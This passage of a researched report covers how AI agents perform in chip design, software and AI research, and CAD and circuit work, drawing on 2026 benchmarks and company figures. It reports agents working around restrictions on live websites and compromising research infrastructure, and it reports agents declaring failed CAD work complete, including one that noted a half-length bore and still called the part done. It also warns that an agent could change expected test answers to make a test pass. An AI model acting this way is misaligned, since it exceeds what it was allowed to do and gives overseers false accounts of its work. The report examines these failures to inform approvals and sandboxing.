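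By July, Synopsys (2026) was advertising a "fully autonomous" verification agent that it said reached verified hardware code up to 50 times faster. A footnote defines the baseline as traditional workflows without Synopsys's agent technology, but does not identify a design or a team. In September, Synopsys presented Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents, and planned to make it generally available by the end of the year (Downing, 2026).

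*Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) reports smaller gains in early results from AMD's evaluation of a different Synopsys agent, with debugging time reduced by 25 to 40 percent. Burke, an analyst whose firm works with technology companies, argues that hardware engineers treat autonomy levels as marketing until someone proves them, and is waiting for audited baselines behind the 50-fold claim. XPU.pub (2026), a site that covers processors, expects most organisations to keep a person in the loop even for steps that ChipStack could run alone.

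The level number is therefore of little use to a firm deciding how to supervise such an agent. The firm would learn more by asking which steps run without approval, who can stop them and what the agent may change.

### Whole processors designed by agents

Verkor, a start-up, has published more detail about its agent than the large vendors have about theirs. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent received 219 words of requirements for a simple processor based on RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a program that simulates how a correct RISC-V processor behaves. In 12 hours, it produced hardware code and a finished layout with a clock rate of 1.48 GHz, below the requested 1.6 GHz. The processor is about as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011.

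The agent wrote its own testbenches, but many of the expected answers came from Spike. In one test, the design wrote a value to register 5 where Spike wrote to register 2. The agent traced the difference to a jump instruction. After jumping to a new place in the program, the processor still carried out an instruction it had already fetched from the old one. Because the agent had not written Spike, the comparison could expose a mistake that the agent might have repeated in its own tests.

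Verkor did not manufacture the processor, which Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* lists as a limitation. The layout uses ASAP7, a set of manufacturing rules made for research, which no factory offers. To build the chip, a company would have to repeat the layout and the final checks with a real factory's rules.

Krishna and colleagues also found that small changes to the requirements affected the agent's design. When one line limited the processor to an average of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and kept working until the design met the limit. Without that line, the agent sometimes produced a much slower design that still computed the right answers.

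The second version of the agent took on larger jobs. It designed an accelerator for running language models in about 80 hours, starting from a page of instructions, two research references and an existing software version of the algorithm. It then fitted the design to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The agent checked an encryption circuit against an established software library on about 100,000 random inputs, and an arithmetic unit against another library in 918,000 tests. The system test of the accelerator was weaker because Verkor had few simulation servers. The agent could test it on only 64 tokens of text, while Krishna and colleagues would have liked to test 32,000.

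In October 2026, *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* described agents that extended a basic processor and measured the results on a physical FPGA board. A person set the goals, suggested directions, approved work and decided when to stop. The researchers recorded 115 simulations and 40 FPGA builds but only four runs on the board.

Architect Labs, another start-up, announced in August 2026 that its agents had designed and verified an AI accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, working from a specification written by two human architects. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, relays the company's account that every block reached coverage above 95 percent and that the checks included commercial verification tools, the company's own formal prover and tests on an FPGA that ran real language models. The agents wrote the entire test environment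 from the same specification they used for the design.

In November, Architect Labs presented a processor called Frostbite. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents worked on everything from the instruction set to the layout. People chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). In simulation, Architect Labs measured 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core. On the 15 programs kept out of the tuning, the figure fell to 3.83 times (Downing, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, 2026). The difference is the part of the advantage that came from fitting the design to the tuning programs.

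None of these projects has reported a manufactured chip, so nobody can yet compare agents with the 5 percent figure in the Siemens survey. Language models have contributed to hardware sent for manufacture, but a person did much more of the work. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) cites Chip-Chat, an earlier project in which an engineer designed a small processor in conversation with a model, debugged it and submitted it to a shared manufacturing service.

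### When an agent writes its own tests

The watchdog's specification requires a restart after 1,000 clock cycles without a signal. Suppose the chip has a main clock that ticks 100 million times a second and a slow clock that ticks 32,768 times a second and keeps running when the main one stops. If the architect meant the slow clock but the agent assumes the main one, the restart will come after 10 microseconds without a signal instead of about 30 milliseconds.

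The agent writes a counter that runs on the main clock. Its test withholds the signal for 999 main-clock cycles, checks that nothing happens, and then checks for a restart one cycle later. The design passes. The agent also states the formal property in main-clock cycles, and the tool proves it for every possible input. Coverage reaches 100 percent because the tests exercise every line of the watchdog's code. The layout checks pass too, because they don't depend on which clock the architect meant.

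The first chips come back from the factory and never start. Their software needs two milliseconds to start and send its first signal, but the watchdog restarts the processor every 10 microseconds. The design tools all worked correctly, but they checked the design against tests that rested on the same wrong assumption.

Chip companies have traditionally reduced this risk by having one engineer write the design and another write the tests. If the two interpret a sentence in the specification differently, a test fails and they ask the architect. This protection disappears when one agent does both jobs, or when several agents work from one interpretation.

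ChipStack's agents share a "Mental Model", which Benson (2026), in *Cadence Unwraps Agentic AI Super Agent for Chip Design and Verification*, describes as a stored representation of the designer's intent, built from specifications and existing code. Kartik Hegde of Cadence told Benson that it serves as the source of truth for both design and verification and keeps the language model from inventing things. It should also stop two agents from giving the same instruction different codes. But if the Mental Model wrongly puts the watchdog on the main clock, every agent that relies on it will repeat the error. Engineers would do well to review the Mental Model before any code.

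More tests, higher coverage or more proofs from the agent would not reveal the watchdog error. A second agent that wrote tests without seeing the design might well choose the same clock. That agent would be more useful if it listed every reading of each sentence in the specification, so that the architect could pick the right one in a few seconds.

A stronger remedy is to get the expected answers from a source other than the agent. Spike provided them for Verkor's processor, and the encryption library provided them for its encryption circuit. Many people had used both references long before the agent began its work. However, such references exist mainly for standard functions, and nobody publishes one for the watchdog on a new chip.

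For those parts, the team can run the product's real software on the design before manufacture, either in simulation or on an FPGA. The start-up software would fail within the first milliseconds and expose the watchdog error, because its programmers had relied on the intended timing. The architect can also write a few tests before the agent starts, including one that checks that 20 milliseconds of silence doesn't trigger a restart. Krishna and colleagues expect teams to move verification work earlier in this way. The agent should be able to run the architect's tests but not edit them, or it might make a failing test pass by changing the expected answer.

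### The case for people at the specification

Mohammed argues that engineers should take part from the specification onwards. In Mohammed's experiments, an agent designed several processors from a structured description of their parts, which either a person or the agent could write. The agent's own descriptions often left out the definition of the processor's instructions or contained contradictory settings.

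Those gaps caused errors later. The agent wrote individual modules well, but modules that had passed their own tests failed when it joined them. The part that decodes instructions and the part that executes them used different codes for the same instruction, and connections between modules had mismatched widths. Mohammed solved this by defining the instructions in one place and regenerating both the modules and their tests from that definition.

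Mohammed concludes that the architect must resolve anything ambiguous or incomplete before the agent proceeds, and that future agents should ask for missing information instead of assuming it. Mohammed's workflow also requires a person to approve every fix to a failed module.

The second requirement already looks too strict for routine debugging. Mohammed used 2025 models on simple processors, but Verkor's agent later fixed its own bugs on larger designs without approval for each fix. A wrong fix in simulation wastes some computing time, and the next test will usually catch it if the expected answer came from a source other than the agent.

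The argument about specifications has held up better. A more capable model may notice that the watchdog sentence is ambiguous, but it can't work out which clock the architect meant if nobody wrote it down. Krishna and colleagues say that the second Design Conductor can develop its own specification from a general concept. Yet they call human review the major bottleneck, and the only solution they have found is for designers to think through the key constraints before the agent starts. Verkor has a commercial interest in autonomy, so its agreement with Mohammed on this point carries some weight.

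A person who reviews the specification will still miss some errors. For example, an architect who has always used the slow clock for watchdogs may not notice that the sentence has two meanings. Siemens EDA likewise notes that some assumptions surface only when the finished chip first runs. Corrections become expensive after tape-out, and Cadence leaves the sign-off before it to people. Whoever signs off should know which of the passing tests had expected answers that came from outside the agent, and whether the real software has run on the design.

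## Writing software and running AI experiments

Chip suppliers mostly publish how much their agents speed up work, from which customers can learn little about how often the agents fail. AI companies have begun to publish success rates for the agents their own staff use to write software and run experiments. Each company has a stake in the results and measures success differently, but OpenAI's figures show that agents in one workplace can be reliable at one task and poor at another.

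### One workplace, very different success rates

Researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, build new models by trying out changes in small experiments and then training a large model on thousands of processors. They hand much of this work to agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, the company estimated how often the agents finish a task without human help. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

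| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. If they stopped delegating tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Monitoring a training run means watching for problems while the model learns. The signals are mostly numbers, such as an error measure that suddenly rises, and many of the faults have happened before. Code that serves a model delivers the finished model's answers to users. It has to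 run fast on particular hardware while thousands of people use it at once, so code that gives the right answers can still be too slow to use. These differences probably explain much of the gap.

A 46 percent success rate can still be worth having. Suppose a task would take an engineer three hours, checking the agent's result takes half an hour, and the engineer starts again from scratch after a failure. The engineer then spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 hours, or about 2.1 hours, and saves almost an hour. Delegation saves time as long as

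checking time < success rate × time the task would take a person

If an agent succeeds at a three-hour task 79 percent of the time, checking its work can take up to 2 hours and 22 minutes before delegating stops saving time. At a 25 percent success rate, the limit is 45 minutes. These limits assume that the check catches every failure. If it misses some, the firm saves time by accepting errors.

Many failed attempts can be corrected rather than restarted. OpenAI's first report under the same title, published in September, found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Many of the longer tasks succeeded only because researchers were supervising on the loop.

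For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. This may make the agents look more successful than they were, because errors are easy to miss in tasks whose results are hard to judge. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports can't be treated as one series.

People at OpenAI still decided what to work on, which results to pursue and whether to deploy a system. Very little of the agents' output in September was high-level planning. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that the ideas they discussed behind one model, GPT-6 Astra, came from people, but that an agent had helped to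 produce key insights for the next version. The division of work between people and agents is therefore changing, and a firm that sets its supervision rules by task will have to revise them.

### Why the companies' figures do not compare

Other AI companies publish similar-sounding figures that measure different things. Google DeepMind found in October that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of its code changes, as Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae (2026) in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This share is one of the measures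 it proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

| Company | Figure | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% | Tasks of two to four hours that researchers gave to agents | The agent succeeded without human help |
| Google | 88% | Code changes | A person steered or contributed |
| Anthropic | Over 90% | Code contributions | Claude wrote the code |
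| Anthropic | 26% | All AI research and development, weighted by human working time | Claude did most of the task from a broad prompt, under supervision |

All four figures could be true of one laboratory in the same week. It might have 100 jobs, each of which would take a person three hours. Its researchers could keep 50 and give the other 50 to agents, which finish 23 alone. That is 46 percent of the jobs the agents were given, which is OpenAI's measure, but only 23 percent of the laboratory's work. Agents would lead somewhat more than 23 percent of the work by Anthropic's measure, because it allows for supervision.

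Suppose the laboratory also makes 50 code changes that week. Only six come from jobs that agents finished alone, since the other 17 such jobs were tasks like watching a training run, which don't change code. People therefore contributed to 44 of the 50 changes, or 88 percent, which matches Google's figure. Agents may still have written 90 percent of the code, because researchers now describe what they want and have an agent write it, even in the jobs they keep.

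The share of code that AI writes is the least useful of these figures to a firm deciding how much to supervise AI, because it would be the same whether an engineer approved every line or none. The 26 percent figure is closer to what the firm needs, but Anthropic based it partly on ratings by Claude, the system whose work it was measuring.

The companies also disagree about whether agents speed up research as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that agents were automating some parts of the work but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). METR, an outside evaluation organisation, found that Anthropic's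 models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Running experiments and deciding which to run

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how a Chinese research team trained a language model of the same name from scratch, with agents helping at every stage from preparing data to deployment. The model has about seven billion parameters. Nine core contributors rated the agents as more autonomous in running experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms.

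One of the team's experiments shows how these kinds of work differ. The researchers compared six designs for the part of the model that relates each word to earlier ones. They trained a model with each design on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then measured its speed and prediction error. An agent could start such runs, restart any that crash and tabulate the results, with a number to check at each step. But the team then had to choose between the design with the lowest error, 1.92, and the fastest design, which had an error of 1.93. It chose the faster one, a decision that required judgment because no test could establish whether the extra speed was worth 0.01 of error. The team had also used its own judgment, rather than a test, to pick the six designs.

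The self-assessment shows where the people who did the work felt they had to step in, which an outsider could hardly find out otherwise, but not how often the agents made errors that nobody noticed. A contributor who never spotted a faulty deployment would rate deployment as highly autonomous. The nine contributors had also helped build the system, which their article presents as an advance, so they may have rated it generously. Generosity would probably raise all the ratings, so their order is more believable than their exact levels. The team had given its agents validated scripts and notes from earlier debugging, and another team without these might get lower autonomy even on deployment.

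Outside tests support the low rating for algorithm design. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15 percent of the human technique's gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early version of the test uses only one human technique for comparison. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise calls agents' poor performance on open-ended research an unresolved bottleneck.

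Agents do well at this work once someone has fixed the goal and the measure of success. They do worse at choosing a direction, where evidence of whether the choice was right comes late or not at all. Engineering design has a similar division between a stress engineer's analysis of load cases and the choice of a concept.

### Twice the code, but not twice the product

When agents write code faster, people have more of it to check. Developers normally submit each change as a pull request, which someone else reviews before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) tracked 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise.

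The steady share is good news about the quality of each change, but the number of errors can still rise as a team makes more changes. If a team used to revert 2 changes in 100, it now reverts 4 in 200. Reverts also leave out errors that nobody has found or that developers fixed with a further change. A firm that sets a target for pull requests may get smaller ones, because developers can split one piece of work into two.

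Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how much of the extra coding reached users, as described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases). Some of the extra code may have improved the releases. But the result also fits a process in which deciding, testing and reviewing now take most of the time, much as faster verification shortens a chip project by less than half.

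Macedo proposes measuring the cost per accepted change, which is the money spent on agents divided by the number of changes that pass verification. A design office could count accepted drawings or analyses in the same way. The measure would be more complete if it included the hours engineers spend checking, since a cheap agent whose work takes all day to review may cost more overall than an expensive one.

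### Where people place approvals

Macedo examined fifty published agent loops, which are reusable instructions that tell an agent what to do, how to check the work and when to stop. Of these, 36 percent included human approval, concentrated on destructive, production, financial or external actions, such as deleting a database or changing the live system that customers use. Software did most of the checking, and only one loop relied mainly on a person to check whether the work was correct.

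Macedo also recommends keeping human approval for irreversible steps, citing research in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily. Firms that rely on plan approval, as the first GKN engineer partly did, risk the same mistake. Anthropic has described using an approval step for deployment in its own work, where Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

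The 36 percent figure comes from one public catalogue, which Macedo read and classified alone. Because people choose which loops to publish, the catalogue may contain more careful designs than companies use in private. It shows what some practitioners consider sensible but doesn't show how well their approvals work.

An approval also protects only against actions that the agent submits for approval. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, agents also compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used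 for training and restored it with tighter restrictions.

Both companies responded by limiting what their agents could reach. An agent might not follow an instruction to stay off a website, but it can't open the website without a network connection. Macedo lists an isolated environment without network access, login details that work only on test systems, and a spending cap. An engineering firm could give an agent a copy of the CAD model and let it read released drawings but not replace them. The agent would have no login for the purchasing system or the machines on the shop floor, so it could not order a mould or start a cut even if it misread its task.

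### What carries over to physical design

Software teams can tolerate frequent agent failures because they can undo most changes. Version control keeps every earlier state of the code. A team can release a change to one user in a hundred, watch for errors and return to the previous version within minutes. Other digital work can be almost as easy to correct. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

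Nobody can undo a casting in this way. If an agent makes one wall of a pump housing too thin and a foundry casts 300 of them, the firm has to scrap the batch, change the mould and wait for new castings.

An error in a physical design may also take much longer to appear. A faulty software update often produces complaints within hours, but a casting can pass its pressure test and crack from fatigue two years later. By then the firm may have used the same wall thickness in four other products. A low revert rate in software means few errors appeared after people used the code. A design office has no comparable figure when it releases a drawing, so it has to find errors through analysis, prototypes and review.

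Before the housing is released for manufacture, an agent can try fifty wall thicknesses overnight and discard forty-nine of them. A firm can therefore adopt much of the arrangement used in software, letting the agent experiment freely on a copy of the design, running software checks at each step and requiring human approval before anything goes to the foundry. It should not adopt the software industry's tolerance for finding errors after release. A software release is often a trial, but releasing the housing means accepting it for manufacture, so the person who approves it needs much stronger evidence.

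Checking time also differs between tasks. Software tests run in minutes, but an engineer may need two hours to check a stress model that took three hours to build, because modelling the supports and the contact between parts requires judgement. By the formula above, delegating that model would save time only if the agent succeeded more than 67 percent of the time. OpenAI's 79 percent for monitoring training runs would be high enough, but its 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks would not. Neither figure is evidence of how well an agent would build a stress model, so a firm has to measure that itself.

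Engineering firms also write software, and the lessons apply more directly to that work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners, in which agents updated and sped up old scientific programs. Much of the work shifted from writing code to checking the results, and the agents could not judge whether the science was right. Many design offices depend on similar old programs to calculate loads or fatigue life.

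Restoring such a program is easy, but it doesn't fix the parts that engineers have already designed with it. If an agent introduces an error into a fatigue calculation in March and someone finds it in September, the firm can restore the old code in a minute, but it must then trace every part it sized with the faulty version in those six months. Before anyone uses a program that an agent has changed for design work, an engineer should run it on past analyses with known answers, including some from parts that failed.

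## CAD models, drawings and circuit schematics

A new part or circuit has no known answer to check it against, unlike a rewritten fatigue program, which an engineer can test on old parts with known results. Software can confirm that a model of the pump bracket is a proper solid with 9 mm holes, but not that 9 mm suits the bolts. Tests from 2026 show that agents have become good at rebuilding a single part from a dimensioned drawing. They are much less reliable at changing a design, making several parts fit together or designing a circuit from scratch.

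### How an agent makes a part

An agent usually makes a part by writing a program. For a bracket, the program might set a thickness of 4 mm, draw an outline, extend it into a plate and cut four holes at a fixed distance from the edges. A geometry engine then calculates the faces and edges of the solid. In a parametric model, the CAD software keeps every step and dimension, so an engineer can change the thickness to 5 mm and the software rebuilds whatever depends on it. The agent measures the solid or looks at pictures of it, compares it with the request and revises the program.

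Measuring the parts prevents many silent errors. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) compared models that wrote each part in one go with agents that used tools to check their work. The models produced 22 silently wrong parts in 156 attempts (14.1 percent), while the agents produced 5 in 156 (3.2 percent). The errors were large, such as a missing recess for a bolt head or a hole on the wrong circle, and halving the permitted deviations changed none of the verdicts.

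An agent can also find an error and leave it uncorrected. In the same study, one agent made a bushing, a kind of sleeve, with a bore 15 mm deep instead of the required 30 mm. The geometry engine reported the depth, and the agent mentioned in its final reply that the bore was half as long as required, but it still declared the part done. A firm can prevent this by having conventional software compare each measured dimension with the required one and block the part if they differ.

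More rounds of revision don't always reduce errors. Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, tested GPT-6 Astra on cases from engineering practice and found that errors often rose and fell from one revision to the next. Correcting one feature sometimes damaged another that depended on it.

### What the newest benchmarks measure

Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, gave 13 combinations of model and agent software 100 tasks in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. Each result gets a geometry score, g, for how closely its volume, surface and other properties match a reference model. It also gets a specification score, s, for its named dimensions. On tasks with ten or more dimensions, each one that is wrong or that the software can't measure costs a tenth of s. The two scores combine as

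task score = 2gs / (g + s)

so a part that scores zero on either gets nothing. On one task, a plate with 86 dimensions, Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of them wrong and scored zero, while Claude Fable 5.1 got all 86 right and scored 0.999.

| Task | Number of tasks | Best average score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a part from a text description | 30 | 55.5% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Create a part, then edit it | 30 | 44.4% | GPT-6 Astra |
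| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing | 40 | 84.7% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| All tasks | 100 | 61.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

These percentages are average marks, not success rates. On 85 of the 100 tasks, no system earned a perfect score, and 30 percent of all attempts scored zero. Each system had one attempt per task, so the results don't show how much a system's marks vary between runs.

Progress has also been uneven. With the same agent software, Opus 5.5 scored 22 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 5, on drawings but only 3 points higher on creating and editing. A firm that upgrades its AI model therefore can't assume that performance will improve on every CAD task.

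The scores may understate what the agents can do. Part of the geometry score depends on how the surface divides into faces, so a correct shape can lose marks if the agent built it using different steps from the reference. Chen and colleagues work for gNucleus AI, the company that wrote the scoring software, but they have published the tasks, code and results.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of engineering work, with 1,301 tasks in 26 programs for CAD, simulation, manufacturing, buildings, electronics and 3D graphics. On most tasks, an agent scores nothing unless it meets every criterion. The researchers tested seven models on 306 of the tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. They did not test Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

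Agents did worst when they had to carry a design from one program to another, succeeding in only 6 of 168 attempts. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale on import, and in another the agent entered a load as a pressure where the task required a force. When the researchers let agents choose their own software and steps on four of these tasks, 13 of 28 attempts reached the engineering target, compared with none of 28 when the task prescribed the sequence. Most firms prescribe at least some of the sequence, since colleagues and suppliers need files in particular formats.

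When the two best AI models failed, they usually declared the work complete anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 87 percent of its failures and Opus 5 in 74 percent. In one case, the agent had cut a channel into the wrong face of a part. Rendered views of the CAD model don't solve this, because they can't confirm an exact depth or angle.

### Parts that must fit, work and survive a change

Many CAD benchmarks score how closely a shape matches a reference, often by the share of volume they have in common. *DrawScore* (2026) examined 1,188 models made by agents and found local errors in some that had nearly perfect volume overlap scores. Moving a set of bolt holes by 0.9 mm hardly changes the overlap, but the bolts may no longer fit.

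Zou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra three drawing tasks that each required several parts for one assembly, and checked whether the parts fit together. One set did, one had overlapping parts, and one could not be assembled because structures were missing and dimensions were wrong. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but all came from real engineering work.

The agent did better at meeting written requirements, and met every one in all 12 tasks that started from text. But some of its CAD models had gaps where parts should join, or drive components that could not transmit motion. The requirements didn't include these connections because an engineer would take them for granted.

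A model also has to work when someone changes it later. Zou and colleagues asked the agent to turn 11 fixed shapes into editable models, and six of the models were valid solids. They tried ten changes on each valid model. Of the 60 changes, 52 worked, but only four models rebuilt correctly after all ten. In one case, making a housing deeper closed its holes. A person who looks only at the original model can't see this fault, and it may not appear until a colleague changes a dimension. To find such faults, a firm can have software change each main dimension and rebuild the part before an engineer accepts it.

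Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026) tested eight older models in *CADEngBench*, with one attempt at each task, and found a similar gap between valid parts and usable ones. Of 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 58 percent of those broke at least one stated requirement or manufacturing rule. The models succeeded in 59 to 72 percent of cases when editing a design they were given, but in only 5 to 30 percent when creating a part that met the requirements. The editing task in Parametric CAD Bench is harder because the agent must first build the part itself. Small edits to an engineer's own model may therefore be a better first task for an agent than creating new parts.

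### Why a clash check can pass parts that don't fit

Suppose a slot 50.0 ± 0.1 mm wide must hold two spacers, each 24.9 ± 0.1 mm thick. CAD models normally show parts at their nominal size, without the tolerances, so the gap in the model is

50.0 − 2 × 24.9 = 0.2 mm

A clash check, which looks for solids that overlap, passes the design. But the workshop may deliver a 49.9 mm slot and two 25.0 mm spacers. All three are within tolerance, and the gap is then

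49.9 − 2 × 25.0 = −0.1 mm

The spacers are 0.1 mm too thick for the slot. How often this happens depends on how the sizes vary. If every size in the permitted range is equally likely and the three sizes vary independently, parts will overlap in about 2 percent of assemblies. If the sizes instead follow a bell curve around the nominal value, with the limits at three standard deviations, parts will overlap in about 1 in 3,800. Overlap is more likely when both spacers come from the same oversized batch.

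Spacers of 24.8 ± 0.1 mm would leave a gap of at least 0.1 mm, but the gap could be as large as 0.7 mm. Only someone who knows what the spacers are for can decide whether they may be that loose.

An agent can do this calculation with a one-line script. It is harder to notice that these three dimensions need to be checked together, especially when they are on separate drawings. A high score on Parametric CAD Bench is little evidence that an agent would get such a fit right, because the benchmark by default accepts a dimension within 1 percent of the target, which is half a millimetre on a 50 mm slot. A 49.6 mm slot would pass the dimension check but be too narrow for two spacers of exactly nominal size.

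The other standard checks have similar limits.

| Deterministic check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solid | A surface that has gaps or cuts through itself | A sound solid of the wrong shape |
| Clash | Parts that overlap at nominal size | Overlaps within tolerance, and parts that should touch but don't |
| Manufacturing rules | A wall that is too thin, or a hole too deep for its width | Whether the workshop can clamp the part and reach every surface |
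| Electrical rules | Unconnected pins and short circuits | A pin connected to the wrong signal |
| Layout rules | Copper tracks that are too thin or too close together | A permitted layout that picks up too much electrical noise |

Firms should run all of these checks on everything an agent makes, because they cost almost nothing. More specific tests can check some of a part's functions. *CAD-bench* includes 17 tasks on which software tests dimensions, threads and the motion of gear trains. But someone who knows what the part is for has to write such a test for each function.

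### First-pass review of drawings

Before a firm releases a drawing, a second engineer normally checks it for faults. Some of this work is clerical, such as checking that the title block (the table in the corner of the sheet) gives the part number and material, and that its revision letter matches the release record. The reviewer also looks for missing dimensions and for symbols that don't follow the drawing standard.

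An agent can take over much of the clerical work. Once the agent has read the revision letter on a drawing, conventional software can compare that letter with the record. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, a model from 2025, correctly answered 98 percent of questions about text and tables on mechanical drawings.

The same model correctly answered only 78 percent of questions about anomalies, and GPT-5 71 percent. Experts made some of these questions by deleting a necessary dimension, adding a redundant one or entering a wrong size. To notice a missing dimension, a reader must work out whether the remaining ones fully define the shape. A small model that the researchers trained for mechanical drawings reached 87 percent, so special training may be worthwhile for a firm with many drawings to check. The figures don't separate missed faults from false alarms.

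Large sheets are harder still. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 377 questions about 107 complete sheets. Many of the questions require combining information from several views. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, answering 59 percent of the questions about mechanical drawings correctly. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 85 percent for rebuilding parts from drawings, because the agents in that test could measure and revise their work, while the models here had to answer from one look at the sheet. Giving four models enlarged sections of each sheet as well raised their average accuracy across all types of drawing from 36 to 49 percent. A firm testing an AI drawing reviewer should therefore let it zoom in on parts of the sheet.

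### Checking a circuit against its datasheets

A circuit schematic shows which pins of which components connect to each other. Engineers then lay out the board by placing the components and routing copper tracks between them. Electrical rule checks test the schematic and layout rule checks test the board, but neither verifies that a connection is the right one. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rule check confirms that a processor's reset pin is connected to something, but not that it is connected to the correct reset circuit.

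The correct connection is in the component's datasheet, which can be more than 100 pages long, and a board may have hundreds of components. DRCY, an agent system, makes a first pass through this material. It groups related components, finds their datasheets and extracts each pin's function and allowable voltages. Several agents then review each group separately, and another compares their findings and rechecks any that only one agent reported. Engineers receive comments with links to the datasheets. Reviewing a ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different components takes less than 20 minutes.

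Dumont and colleagues work for AllSpice, which supplies DRCY, and they publish neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. DRCY's repeated reviews should remove some random errors, but they won't help if every reviewer works from the same wrong datasheet extract. Such errors are common enough to matter. In *PCBSchemaGen* (2026), a language model assigned a role to each component pin with an accuracy of 0.91, on a 0-to-1 scale that counts both wrong and missing labels. Repairs and spot checks against the datasheets raised this to at least 0.99. A firm that uses the same components on many boards could check each extract once and reuse it.

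Models seem to be much better at reading circuits than at designing them. In *PCB-QA* (Srinivasan and Turnbull, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered 93 percent of 480 questions about existing boards correctly. In *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026), models had to design a schematic from requirements and datasheets, and the best one passed only 8.15 percent of the tests. Both studies used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the newest ones may do better.

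The EngiWorld benchmark includes circuit board layout in KiCad, an open-source design program. The agent has to reduce a layout's cost without breaking any engineering constraint, and an infeasible layout scores zero. The benchmark scores only the design files, so a good result doesn't show that the finished board would stay cool or work without interference.

A firm can also check whether components are compatible before it has a schematic. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification for Early-Stage, Pre-Schematic Embedded System Design* (2026) presents a tool that compares datasheets with a plain-language description of how the main components connect. An engineer who finds two incompatible components at this stage can replace one without redrawing anything.

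### Missed faults and false alarms

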